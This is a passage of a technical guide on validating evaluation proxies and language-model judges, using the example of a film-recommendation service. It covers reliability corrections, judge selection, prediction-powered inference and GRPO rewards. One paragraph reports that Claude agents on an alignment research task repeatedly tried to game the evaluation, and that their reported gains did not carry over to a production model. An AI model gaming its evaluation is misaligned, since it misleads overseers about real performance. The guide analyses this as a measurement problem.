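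A proxy can also be unreliable on single pairs but accurate on averages. Suppose viewers prefer version B on every request, and B's lead on the proxy is normally distributed with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. B then scores higher on only about 58% of requests. Over 400 requests, the average lead has a standard error of 0.0025, a quarter of the mean lead, so B will almost always have the higher average score. Averaging works here because the errors are random and cancel out. But if the proxy also adds 0.02 to the scores of longer texts, and version A's texts are longer, A will lead by 0.01 on average, and testing more requests will only make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

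System-level agreement is hard to establish because each system supplies only one data point. A correlation of 0.8 across five systems is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.99. The film service has two versions, so it can make only one comparison. It can add older versions, but if these are much worse, the proxy can easily rank them correctly, which is little evidence that it can compare A with B.

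### Comparing the proxy with simple rules

Suppose the proxy agrees with viewers on 65 of 100 held-out pairs, and a rule that always picks the longer text agrees with them on 62. The pairs on which the proxy and the length rule disagree are more informative than these totals. Say there are 21 such pairs, and viewers side with the proxy on 12 and with the length rule on 9. If viewers were equally likely to side with either, they would side with the proxy on at least 12 of the 21 pairs about a third of the time, so there is little evidence that the proxy contributes anything beyond length.

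The service should try a few other simple rules, such as counting the words that an output shares with the critic's text. For a proxy that uses references, a particularly useful baseline scores each output against the critic's text for a different request. If agreement with viewers barely drops, the proxy is measuring general features of the writing, and the reference adds almost nothing.

### Correcting for unreliable labels

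Human ratings contain errors, so even a perfect proxy would not correlate perfectly with them. Write a human score as *H* = *T* + *e*, where *T* is the underlying judgement and *e* is random error. The reliability, *ρ*, is the share of the variance in *H* that comes from *T*. If the errors are unrelated to both *T* and the proxy *P*, they add to the spread of the human scores but not to their covariance with the proxy. It follows that

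corr(*P*, *T*) = corr(*P*, *H*) / √*ρ*.

If a proxy's observed correlation with human ratings is 0.45 and the reliability of those ratings is 0.6, its estimated correlation with the underlying judgement is 0.45/√0.6, or about 0.58. A perfect proxy would have an observed correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77.

The correction can also make a weak proxy look better than it is. If tired viewers tend to favour long texts and the proxy does too, this shared error raises the observed correlation, and dividing by √*ρ* raises it further.

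The reliability figure must also describe the same scores as the correlation. Suppose each human score is the average of three viewers and a single viewer's reliability is 1/3. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters as *kρ*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*₁), which is 0.6 for three viewers. Developers who used the single-viewer figure would report a corrected correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.58. They also should not correct a within-request correlation with a reliability computed over all requests, because large differences between requests can raise that reliability too.

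The formula also assumes a single underlying judgement. If viewers have different tastes, the correction treats those differences as error, and 0.58 describes agreement with the average taste.

The corrected figure is also less precise than the observed one. With 100 independently sampled outputs, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.28 to 0.59. After correction, it runs from 0.36 to 0.77, even if the reliability is known exactly. Developers should report both correlations.

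Proxies can be unreliable too. Cosine similarity gives the same score every time, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that language-model judges often gave inconsistent scores to the same material on different runs. Developers should not correct for this noise if they plan to run the judge once per output, because it will affect every score they use. If they average several runs to reduce the noise, they should test the average.

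### Splitting the results by how far people agree

A single correlation can also hide where a proxy goes wrong. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people on several labelling tasks. In one, five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, both among the individual people and between their majority label and the majority label from repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 3.

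| Items | Share of items | Between people | Human majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model does worse than a person on the items where the right answer seems clearest. It looks as good as a person in the top row only because of its apparent advantage on the disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in preferences between chatbot answers.

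They also show that random labels can benefit from disputed items. If two people disagree about an item, a third label chosen at random matches one of them or neither, so it agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. A test set full of disputed items can therefore make a useless labeller look about as good as a person.

The table exaggerates the model's shortfall on the unanimous items. The value of 1.00 between people is guaranteed there, because the researchers selected those items for unanimity among the same five people. A sixth person would probably disagree with them occasionally. The top row understates the shortfall, because it compares two majority labels with each other but people only as individuals, and majorities are less noisy. The figures don't show exactly how far the model falls behind a person, but 0.72 against 0.70 is no evidence that it has caught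 up.

The model's repeated runs agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.96, so its mistakes were mostly the same each time and averaging more runs would not remove them. Elangovan and colleagues argue that standard agreement measures allow for random human errors but are not designed to detect systematic errors.

If five viewers judged each pair of recommendations, the film service can report the proxy's accuracy separately for 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes. An accuracy of 55% would be unsurprising on the 3–2 pairs but a serious failure on the unanimous ones, even if the overall accuracy looked acceptable. For ratings on which people may reasonably disagree, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of human ratings with the model's.

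### When several ratings are acceptable

Raters can disagree just because a form makes them choose one answer when they find two reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with response sets, in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

Suppose the film service wants a judge that labels recommendations as warm or wry. Of 100 texts, 40 are only warm, 20 are only wry and 40 are both. Viewers who must choose one label call the mixed texts warm. The first judge labels every clear case correctly and labels the mixed texts wry, so it matches the viewers on 60 texts. The second labels all 100 texts warm and matches them on 80. Forced choice would therefore lead the service to select the second judge, even though it never labels a text wry. If viewers could mark both labels, the first judge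 would give an acceptable answer on all 100 texts and the second on only 80.

Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting judges on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), works through one case using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The mildest answer in the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so some raters who chose it might also have accepted "toxic". The researchers could not tell how many from the data, so they tried several values of β, the probability that a rater who chose the mildest answer would also have accepted "toxic". They counted a comment as toxic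 if at least half the raters would accept that label. They then scored five judges on how often each reached the same verdict as the raters. These are the results for two of the judges.

| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

A developer who selects the judge that most often matches the majority's forced choice will pick Sonnet 3.5 in every row, because β does not affect the forced choices. At β = 0.3, Sonnet 3.5 does about a third worse than Mistral Small.

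Mistral Small's rise from 0.06 to 1.00 is suspicious, though. Raising β can only move comments into the toxic group. If Mistral Small's own ratings stayed the same, it must have called at least 94% of the comments toxic. Calling every comment toxic would then have scored about 0.8 at β = 0.3, close to Mistral Small's 0.84. So Mistral Small may have won mainly because raising β moved the assumed human standard closer to its ratings. The researchers' evidence that β could be 0.3 is also indirect, because it comes from the judges' own answers. Those answers implied values from 0.04 to 0.44, with the two models closest to the human ratings at 0.32 and 0.44.

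The case still shows that the best judge can depend on something forced choices don't record. But choosing a judge by response sets doesn't guarantee a good one either. At β = 0, Mistral Small had the smallest squared error on response sets, yet it matched the raters' verdict on only 6% of comments.

The paper also proves two general results. First, unless one measure of agreement always rises with the other, the two will rank some judges differently for some human ratings. Second, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the form has an option for each possible set. Adding "either" to a yes-or-no question meets that condition. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item on a form with such an option was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on a forced-choice form. The film service should therefore offer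 "both" when it asks about tone, just as it allows ties in comparisons.

### Choosing which items people should label

All these checks need human labels, and a small random sample can be unrepresentative. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose the sample. For example, a service that has 300 outputs and can afford 25 human labels could use this method to choose which outputs people label, then estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with theirs.

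1. The judge and several other models score all 300 outputs.
2. The developers calculate the judge's average correlation with the other models, say 0.70.
3. They draw 20 random samples of 25 outputs and calculate the same average in each.
4. They choose the sample whose average is closest to 0.70 and ask people to label it.
5. They report the correlation between the judge and the people on that sample.

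If the average is 0.50 in one sample and 0.69 in another, the second sample is the better choice. The method assumes that if the judge's agreement with other models is typical on a sample, its agreement with people will be typical there too.

Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, including ratings of stories, news summaries and medical texts. Compared with random samples, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% and reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. In their medical example, it needed 25 labels to match the accuracy of 50 random ones. If an expert costs $500 an hour and spends five minutes on each label, needing 25 fewer labels saves $1,041.67.

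Unell and colleagues repeated each test 40 times. When they averaged the errors over these trials, Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but in single trials it won only 53.8% of the time. A developer normally collects labels once, so the single-trial figure is a better guide to what to expect. With five labels, the method won 57% to 64% of single trials, depending on the agreement measure. With 50, it won 47% to 53%, about as often as random selection did.

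Even where Metric Match helps, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 25 randomly chosen outputs give a correlation of 0.45, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.72, and a somewhat better choice of outputs won't narrow it enough to settle the decision. The usual interval formulas also assume random selection, so they don't strictly apply to a Metric Match sample. For a go-or-no-go decision, the film service may prefer a larger random sample with a valid interval. If it does use Metric Match, it should select whole requests and match on within-request agreement, a variant that Unell and colleagues did not test. Otherwise, it will get a more efficient estimate of the pooled correlation, which is the wrong quantity for choosing between two texts.

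### Making outputs worse on purpose

Held-out pairs may contain few examples of a particular fault. If only two of 100 recommendations name the wrong director, a proxy that misses both errors can still agree well with viewers. Developers can test whether a proxy detects a fault by adding only that fault to good outputs and checking whether the score falls.

Tests that deliberately damage a text should start from the system's own recommendations. The critic's texts already have the top score, so almost any change would lower it and even a poor encoder would seem to pass. The tests also need a control that changes the wording but not the quality, because otherwise a proxy that penalizes every edit would pass them all. A few viewers should confirm that the damaged texts are worse, since moving a sentence sometimes does no harm.

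The table shows invented results for 100 recommendations that viewers rated highly, using cosine similarity to the critic's text as the proxy. The developers decided in advance that the score must fall for at least 90 of the 100 damaged texts. The paraphrases are neither better nor worse than the originals, so the score should fall for between 40 and 60 of them, about as many as would be expected by chance.

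| Change | Example | Times the score fell | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate a claim | "Never dull" becomes "often dull" | 58 | Fail |
| Swap a name | The text credits the wrong director | 74 | Fail |
| Shuffle the sentences | "It" appears before the film's title | 63 | Fail |
| Pad the text | Three sentences that would suit any film follow | 92 | Pass |
| Give a generic answer | "A gripping story with superb performances" replaces the text | 98 | Pass |
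| Copy the prompt | The viewer's own request replaces the text | 81 | Fail |
| Paraphrase (control) | The same content appears in other words | 54 | Pass |

The failure on negation is unsurprising because many encoders give little weight to "not". The result for copied prompts is more alarming, because in 19 cases repeating the viewer's request scored at least as high as a good recommendation. A request for "something gentle, like *Paddington*" may share a title and a mood with the critic's answer, so the two can have similar embeddings even though the request recommends nothing.

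Developers should set a minimum size for the falls in score as well as a minimum count. Suppose padding lowers the score by an average of 0.004, while recommendations for the same request typically differ by 0.02. The proxy passes the padding test on the count, but a padded text could easily outscore a concise one because of some other small difference.

A proxy that fails a test may still be usable. If versions A and B both get directors' names right, the proxy's weakness on names will hardly affect a comparison between them, and the service can check names separately against its film database. The same weakness is more dangerous when the proxy is used as a training reward, because training can make a rare fault common. Developers can run the same tests on a prompted judge, which may detect the negation but give the padded text a higher score.

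### What a pass establishes

Suppose a revised proxy passes the perturbation tests, beats the length rule and matches viewers' preferences on 72% of new same-request pairs. The service can then claim that the proxy usually gives the higher score to the text viewers prefer, for requests, viewers and recommendations like those in the test. It hasn't shown that this will hold for 300-word essays, for an audience of film students, or after a new model writes in a different style. The perturbation tests also cover only the faults that somebody thought to include. Developers need new human judgements on a sample of outputs each time the outputs change noticeably, including when they train a policy on the proxy, because training will shift the outputs in whatever direction raises the score.

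## Deciding whether one system version is better than another

The film service still has to decide whether version B should replace version A. The most direct evidence comes from showing viewers both versions' recommendations for the same request and asking which they prefer. A model judge can supplement a limited number of human judgements, but only if the developers measure its errors and correct for them.

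### Setting up the comparison

The developers should finish version B before drawing a random sample of viewers' recent requests. They should leave out any request they used while tuning B, since they may have adjusted B to suit it. Each version should answer every request once, with the settings it would have in service, because viewers never receive the best of several attempts.

Giving both versions the same requests removes a lot of noise, because some requests are much easier than others. Suppose viewers' ratings have a variance of 1 for each version, and the two versions' ratings on the same request have a correlation of 0.6. The difference between the ratings has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the versions answered different requests, that variance would be 2. The paired design therefore needs only 40% as many requests per version for the same precision.

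Ideally, the person who compares the two texts is the viewer who typed the request, because nobody else knows their mood. They should see the texts in random order and without labels. If a model judge has already compared the texts, its verdict should also stay hidden, because a viewer who knows it is no longer an independent check on the judge. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of how well language models forecast events, took both precautions when it checked a judge against people on 170 events. In the randomized trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Comparing two short texts is a different task, but the trial suggests that people can be easily swayed.

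The developers should record the length of each text so that they can check for a length effect, as they would with a model judge. If B wins only when its text is longer, viewers aren't necessarily making a mistake, because they may value the extra detail.

Developers need to decide in advance how to count ties. Suppose viewers prefer B on 86 requests, A on 54 and neither on 60. Counting each tie as half a win gives B a win rate of (86 + 30)/200 = 58%, while dropping the ties gives 86/140 = 61%. Either method is defensible, but a developer who picks one after seeing the results can choose the more favourable figure.

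The same goes for the number of requests. If the developers test for significance after every 50 pairs and stop at the first significant result, testing up to four times gives them about a 13% chance of finding a difference between two equally good versions, instead of the usual 5%. A simple rule would be to collect 200 pairs and adopt B if the whole 95% interval for its win rate lies above 50%. The service could also set a limit on factual errors, which viewers may not notice.

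### Reading the result

Suppose there are no ties and viewers prefer B on 116 of the 200 requests. The win rate is 58%, and its 95% interval is

0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.58 ± 0.068,

or about 51% to 65%. Under the rule, the service switches to B. It should be modest about the improvement, though, because the data are compatible with viewers preferring B only slightly more often than A.

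However, B's mean cosine similarity to the critic's texts is 0.835, below A's 0.842. Both results can be true because viewers chose the text they liked, while cosine similarity measures resemblance to the critic's texts. Perhaps B matches A's similarity on 160 requests but recommends a different film from the critic's on the other 40 and scores 0.035 lower than A on those. That alone would lower the mean by 40 × 0.035 / 200 = 0.007. If viewers like those films, the change won't make them choose B less often.

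Even a statistically significant drop in similarity is not evidence that A is better. If the differences in cosine have a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.011 to −0.003. The developers could then be fairly confident that B resembles the critic less, but they wanted recommendations that suit viewers, so the viewers' choices should decide which version is better. The similarity scores are still useful for finding requests to inspect, since a large drop may mean that B responded to something other than what the viewer asked for.

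### How many requests to compare

Before collecting judgements, the developers should decide how small an improvement they want to be able to detect. Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size when it exists. For 80% power with the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed to distinguish a true win rate *p* from 50% is

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

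At *p* = 0.55, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.418 = 1.398. Dividing it by 0.05 and squaring the result gives about 780 pairs. The required number of pairs rises steeply as *p* approaches 0.5.

| True win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

With 200 pairs, the service would detect a true win rate of 55% only about 29% of the time. An observed win rate has to reach 57% to be significant at that sample size, so every significant result in B's favour would overstate B's lead. With 92 pairs, TASTE is even less likely to distinguish two models that differ by a few points.

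Comparing many versions at once makes small samples riskier. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested eight prompts for a small model that sorted customer-support tickets. The task had an answer key, and the results on all 120 tickets served as the standard for judging smaller samples. The prompt that scored highest on 20 random tickets was suboptimal 43% of the time. Intervals corrected for the 28 pairwise comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of 20-ticket samples, but in 97% of 80-ticket samples.

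Several votes on the same request do not count as several independent comparisons. If B spoils the ending of a film, all five viewers who judge the pair may reject B for that reason. If each request gets *m* votes, and votes on the same request have correlation *r*, the effective number of votes is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

If five viewers judge each of 160 requests and B wins 55% of the 800 votes, treating the votes as independent gives an interval of about 52% to 58%, which favours B. But if two viewers agree on 70% of pairs, as in the earlier example, their votes have a correlation of about 0.4. Dividing the 800 votes by 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 leaves about 308 effective votes. The interval widens to 49% to 61%, so B's lead is no longer clear.

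The developers can avoid the error by averaging the votes within each request and calculating the interval from the 160 averages. If one viewer judges many requests, they should account for that too, because the viewer's taste affects all of those judgements. For the same number of votes, more requests with one vote each usually give a more precise win rate. Several votes per request are useful if the developers also want to know how much viewers disagree.

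### Correcting a judge with human labels

The service may be unable to afford 780 human judgements, but a model judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for combining human and model judgements. The judge scores a large set of pairs, and both people and the judge score a smaller set. The developers estimate the judge's average error by subtracting people's average score from the judge's on the smaller set. They then subtract that error from the judge's average on the large set.

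Write *f* = 1 when the judge prefers B and 0 when it prefers A, and let *Y* be the same for people. With *N* unlabelled pairs and *n* labelled ones, the corrected win rate is

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *Y*),

where the first sum runs over the unlabelled pairs and the second over the labelled ones.

Suppose the judge prefers B on 62% of 5,000 pairs. On 300 other pairs, which people have labelled, it prefers B on 63% and people prefer B on 55%. The judge overstates B's win rate by eight points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − (63 − 55) = 54%. The 95% interval is

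*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

The interval's width depends mostly on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on 26% of the 300 labelled pairs, the judge might choose B where people chose A on 51 pairs, and the reverse on 27. These errors partly cancel, leaving the net eight points. On each labelled pair, *f* − *Y* is 1, 0 or −1, so its variance is 0.26 − 0.08² = 0.254. Dividing by 300 gives 0.00085, and the 5,000 unlabelled pairs add only 0.00005. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √0.0009, or about six points.

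| Method | Estimated win rate for B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 pairs | 62% | 61% to 63% |
| People alone, 300 pairs | 55% | 49% to 61% |
| Corrected, 26% disagreement | 54% | 48% to 60% |
| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 54% | 50% to 58% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it reflects only the random variation between pairs, not the judge's bias. With 26% disagreement, the correction removes the bias but gives an interval no narrower than the one from human labels alone. With 10% disagreement, the corrected interval is narrower than the human-only one, and its lower end is just above 50%. For these win rates and sample sizes, the judge stops helping at about 24% disagreement.

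A refinement avoids most of the loss from a poor judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which the developers estimate from the data:

*p̂* = mean of *Y* + λ × (mean of *f* on unlabelled pairs − mean of *f* on labelled pairs).

With λ = 0, the estimate is the 55% from the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the 54% calculated above. At 26% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 54.5% with a margin of 5 points. The human labels alone give a margin of 5.6 points, so adding the 5,000 judge scores narrows it slightly.

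Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels,

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*ₜ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and people's scores and *N*ₜ counts all the pairs, labelled or not. In the film example, ρ² is about 0.22 at 26% disagreement, so the 300 labels are worth about 380. At 10% disagreement ρ² is 0.65, and they are worth about 770, close to the number needed to detect a win rate of 55%. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The benefit can be modest even above that threshold. With 30 human labels and 300 scored items, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

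The method relies on the labelled pairs being representative, so developers should select them at random from the requests that the judge scores. If people label only the pairs that look interesting, the judge's error on those pairs may differ from its error on the rest. When the scores are separate ratings instead of comparisons, people need to rate both versions' outputs for each selected request. Labels from critics would correct the judge towards critics' preferences instead of viewers'.

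The developers also can't use the same labelled pairs to adjust the judge's prompt and to estimate its error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions are generated independently of the data used for inference. Arawjo applies this even to informal changes made after reading a few disagreements, because the judge will then look more accurate on those pairs than it is elsewhere.

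Very small labelled sets cause another problem. If the judge happens to match people on all 30 labelled pairs, the formula treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each version, with one small judge error in each direction, and disclosing that they were added.

### What happens with real judges

The correction can still be necessary when a judge agrees well with people. Arawjo tested this on 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (*p* = 0.47). Six language models scored the essays, and their average reached a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores on a random sample of 30 essays per topic, a level conventionally called substantial agreement. The models' scores nevertheless differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.00019).

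The models could tell good essays from bad ones, which produced the high kappa, but they were slightly too generous to one topic and slightly too harsh on another. With hundreds of essays, a small bias is enough to produce a false finding. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of human labels, the test found a difference 5% of the time, as it should when there is almost none. A judge that was slightly too generous to version B would produce the same kind of false finding.

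In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, relying on most agreement measures was riskiest when their values were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is likely because a judge with little random error applies its bias consistently, which makes the bias easy to mistake for a real difference in a test.

A judge's bias can also hide an improvement. In another example, using simulated data, Arawjo gave one version of a feedback tool a true advantage of 1.5 points out of 25 and made its texts shorter. The judge favoured long texts and scored the better version 0.08 points lower. Correcting the estimate with 15 human labels per version put that version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. A routine check would not have revealed the problem, because the judge's agreement with the labels was 0.83.

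Corrected win rates can be too imprecise to settle a decision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models using human labels for 10% of the data. The uncorrected judge was consistently biased. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the 90% intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate about as often as they should, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. An interval from 40% to 68%, for example, includes 50%, so the film service couldn't use it to decide whether to switch.

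Recent judges may also disagree with people too often for the basic correction to help. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers on 68.34% of comparisons and so disagreed on about 32%. With that disagreement rate and the film service's other figures, the basic correction would give a wider interval than the 300 human labels alone.

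*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank models on three benchmarks with answer keys. With correct labels for 5% of the items, the ranking on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking (interval 0.45 to 0.89). This is some evidence that a few labels can be enough to produce a useful ranking, although science answers don't raise the disagreements that matters of taste do.

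### When the same score tunes and grades a version

Developers often improve a system by trying many variants and keeping the one with the best proxy score. That score overstates how good the winner is. Suppose the film service writes 20 prompts that are all as good as version A, and a judge compares each with A on 200 requests. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of them will win about 57% of its comparisons on average, by luck.

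Testing the chosen prompt on fresh requests removes the advantage it gained by luck, so its expected win rate returns to 50%, but this doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the judge gives long texts higher scores, the search will tend to select a prompt that produces them, and the same judge will score that prompt's outputs higher again on new requests. The final comparison therefore needs both fresh requests and a different scorer, preferably viewers. If the service uses a corrected judge, the human labels must cover outputs from the final version of B. The judge's error on an earlier version may be smaller because the search had not yet selected for it.

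*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, describes a score that rose much further than performance elsewhere. Claude agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the winning method on a production model. The agents had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. The production model was larger, which may explain part of the failure, so the case doesn't show how much of the 97% came from fitting the score. Still, developers could discover the shortfall only by testing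 the method elsewhere.

### When the judge is related to one version

If versions A and B run on different companies' models, a judge model from one of those companies may favour the version that shares its style, even when their names are hidden. The same problem arises with embedding similarity if a model related to A's or B's wrote the references.

A judge from a third company reduces the risk. If it gives a different win rate from the first judge, only human labels can show which is closer to viewers' preferences. The correction described above then removes the average bias, whether it came from length, self-preference or something else.

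### When groups of viewers want different versions

An overall win rate can hide opposite preferences in different groups of users. Suppose 140 of the 200 requests in the basic case came from casual viewers and 60 from film enthusiasts.

| Viewers | Requests | B preferred | Win rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 140 | 98 | 70% |
| Enthusiasts | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 116 | 58% |

Switching everyone to B would please most casual viewers and disappoint most enthusiasts. The intervals for the share preferring B are about 62% to 78% among casual viewers and 18% to 42% among enthusiasts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The service could keep both versions and show each group the one it prefers. If it can run only one, it has to make a value judgement about how much weight each group deserves.

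B's overall win rate of 58% also depends on the mix of viewers. If enthusiasts made half the requests, it would be 50%, even if no one's taste changed. This is another reason to draw requests from actual use and to repeat the comparison if the audience changes.

The developers should name the groups they care about before looking at the results. If they examine 20 groups in which A and B are equally good, they should expect about one to show a significant difference by chance. Each group also needs enough pairs of its own. Detecting a 55% win rate among enthusiasts takes 780 pairs from enthusiasts, however many casual viewers take part.

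Correcting for a judge's average error may give the wrong win rate for every group. In the earlier example, the judge overstated B's win rate by eight points. That average could combine an overstatement of two points on 210 pairs from casual viewers with one of 22 points on 90 pairs from enthusiasts, since (210 × 2 + 90 × 22)/300 = 8. Subtracting eight points everywhere would then make B's win rate six points too low with casual viewers and 14 points too high with enthusiasts. To report a win rate for each group, the developers have to estimate the judge's error separately in each.

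### Anthropic's comparison of research steps

Anthropic has published a comparison that raises several of these problems. It wanted to know whether its models were getting better at choosing what to do next in a research project. The researchers used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They selected 129 moments at which a person had taken a detour before the session got back on track. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the person's next step was better.

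Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If the 129 moments are independent, the 95% intervals are about 42% to 60% and 56% to 72%. The intervals overlap, but both models faced the same moments, so comparing them moment by moment would test the improvement better.

The researchers deliberately picked moments when the person's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% does not mean that the model generally chooses better than researchers do. Anthropic says the comparison isn't like for like. The film service would create the same bias if it tested B only on requests that A had handled badly.

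Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose research consisted only of detours and moments like these, and a model won 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest. It would beat people overall only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all moments. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are.

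The second test checked the judge for bias, and it rules out a judge that always sides with Claude. A weaker preference for Claude's suggestions could remain, because the judge belongs to the same family as the models it assesses. Knowing the outcome could also affect its decisions. At a detour, the judge knew that the person's step had gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's alternative, which might have gone worse. Where the person had chosen well, knowing the outcome would count against the model.

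These biases matter less for the comparison over time, since both models faced the same moments and the same opponent. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of improvement than either figure is of how good each model is. The rise could still partly reflect a change in style that the judge favors. Human researchers could test this by judging a random subset of the suggestions without knowing who had made them, and Anthropic could use their answers to correct the judge. Someone would have to carry out a rejected or untried step to learn whether it would have worked better.

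## Using embedding similarity as a training reward

Viewers preferred version B, so the film service wants to improve it further with reinforcement learning. A training run can need scores for several hundred thousand recommendations, so the developers consider using cosine similarity to the critic's text as the reward. Several research groups have trained models with similarity to a reference as the reward. Some of these models improved by other measures, and some got worse.

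### One training step

Each step starts from a request for which the service has a critic's recommendation.

1. The policy writes several recommendations, say four.
2. An encoder, which stays fixed during training, embeds these four texts and the critic's text.
3. The training program calculates each text's cosine similarity to the critic's. Suppose the results are 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.89.
4. The program turns these similarities into rewards and compares the rewards with each other.
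5. It adjusts the policy's weights so that texts with above-average rewards become more probable and texts with below-average rewards become less probable.

Developers commonly use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the last two steps. It gives each output *i* an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If the similarities are used directly as rewards, their mean is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.0255, so the advantages are −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. Each advantage sets the direction and strength of the update for every token in its output. If the recommendation that scored 0.89 suits the viewer's mood but gives away the ending, training makes both features more probable.

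Dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about how widely the rewards were spread. Rewards of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80 produce exactly the same advantages as the group between 0.82 and 0.89. One text in the wider group may be good and another irrelevant, while the texts in the narrower group may differ only in whether they name the director, as the critic did. The policy receives a full-sized update in both cases, whether or not a viewer would notice a difference.

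Even meaningless rewards produce advantages of this size. As a control, *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained two models using random numbers between 0 and 1 as rewards. The larger model's average on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 35.3, and the smaller one's fell from 30.1 to 25.8. Random rewards don't consistently favour any kind of text, so their effects partly cancel over many steps. An encoder's errors are more consistent. If it slightly overrates texts that name the director, it will push the policy towards naming the director whenever a group contains such a text.

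### Shaping the reward

Developers often transform the cosine similarity before using it as a reward. With GRPO, the transformation can make less difference than you would expect from the formulas. The table compares four common choices on the same group of recommendations.

| Reward | Values | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| cos | 0.82, 0.84, 0.85, 0.89 | −1.18, −0.39, 0, 1.57 |
| (cos + 1)/2 | 0.91, 0.92, 0.925, 0.945 | −1.18, −0.39, 0, 1.57 |
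| max(0, cos)⁴ | 0.45, 0.50, 0.52, 0.63 | −1.13, −0.42, −0.04, 1.59 |
| Threshold at 0.84, then rescale | 0, 0, 0.06, 0.31 | −0.73, −0.73, −0.24, 1.70 |

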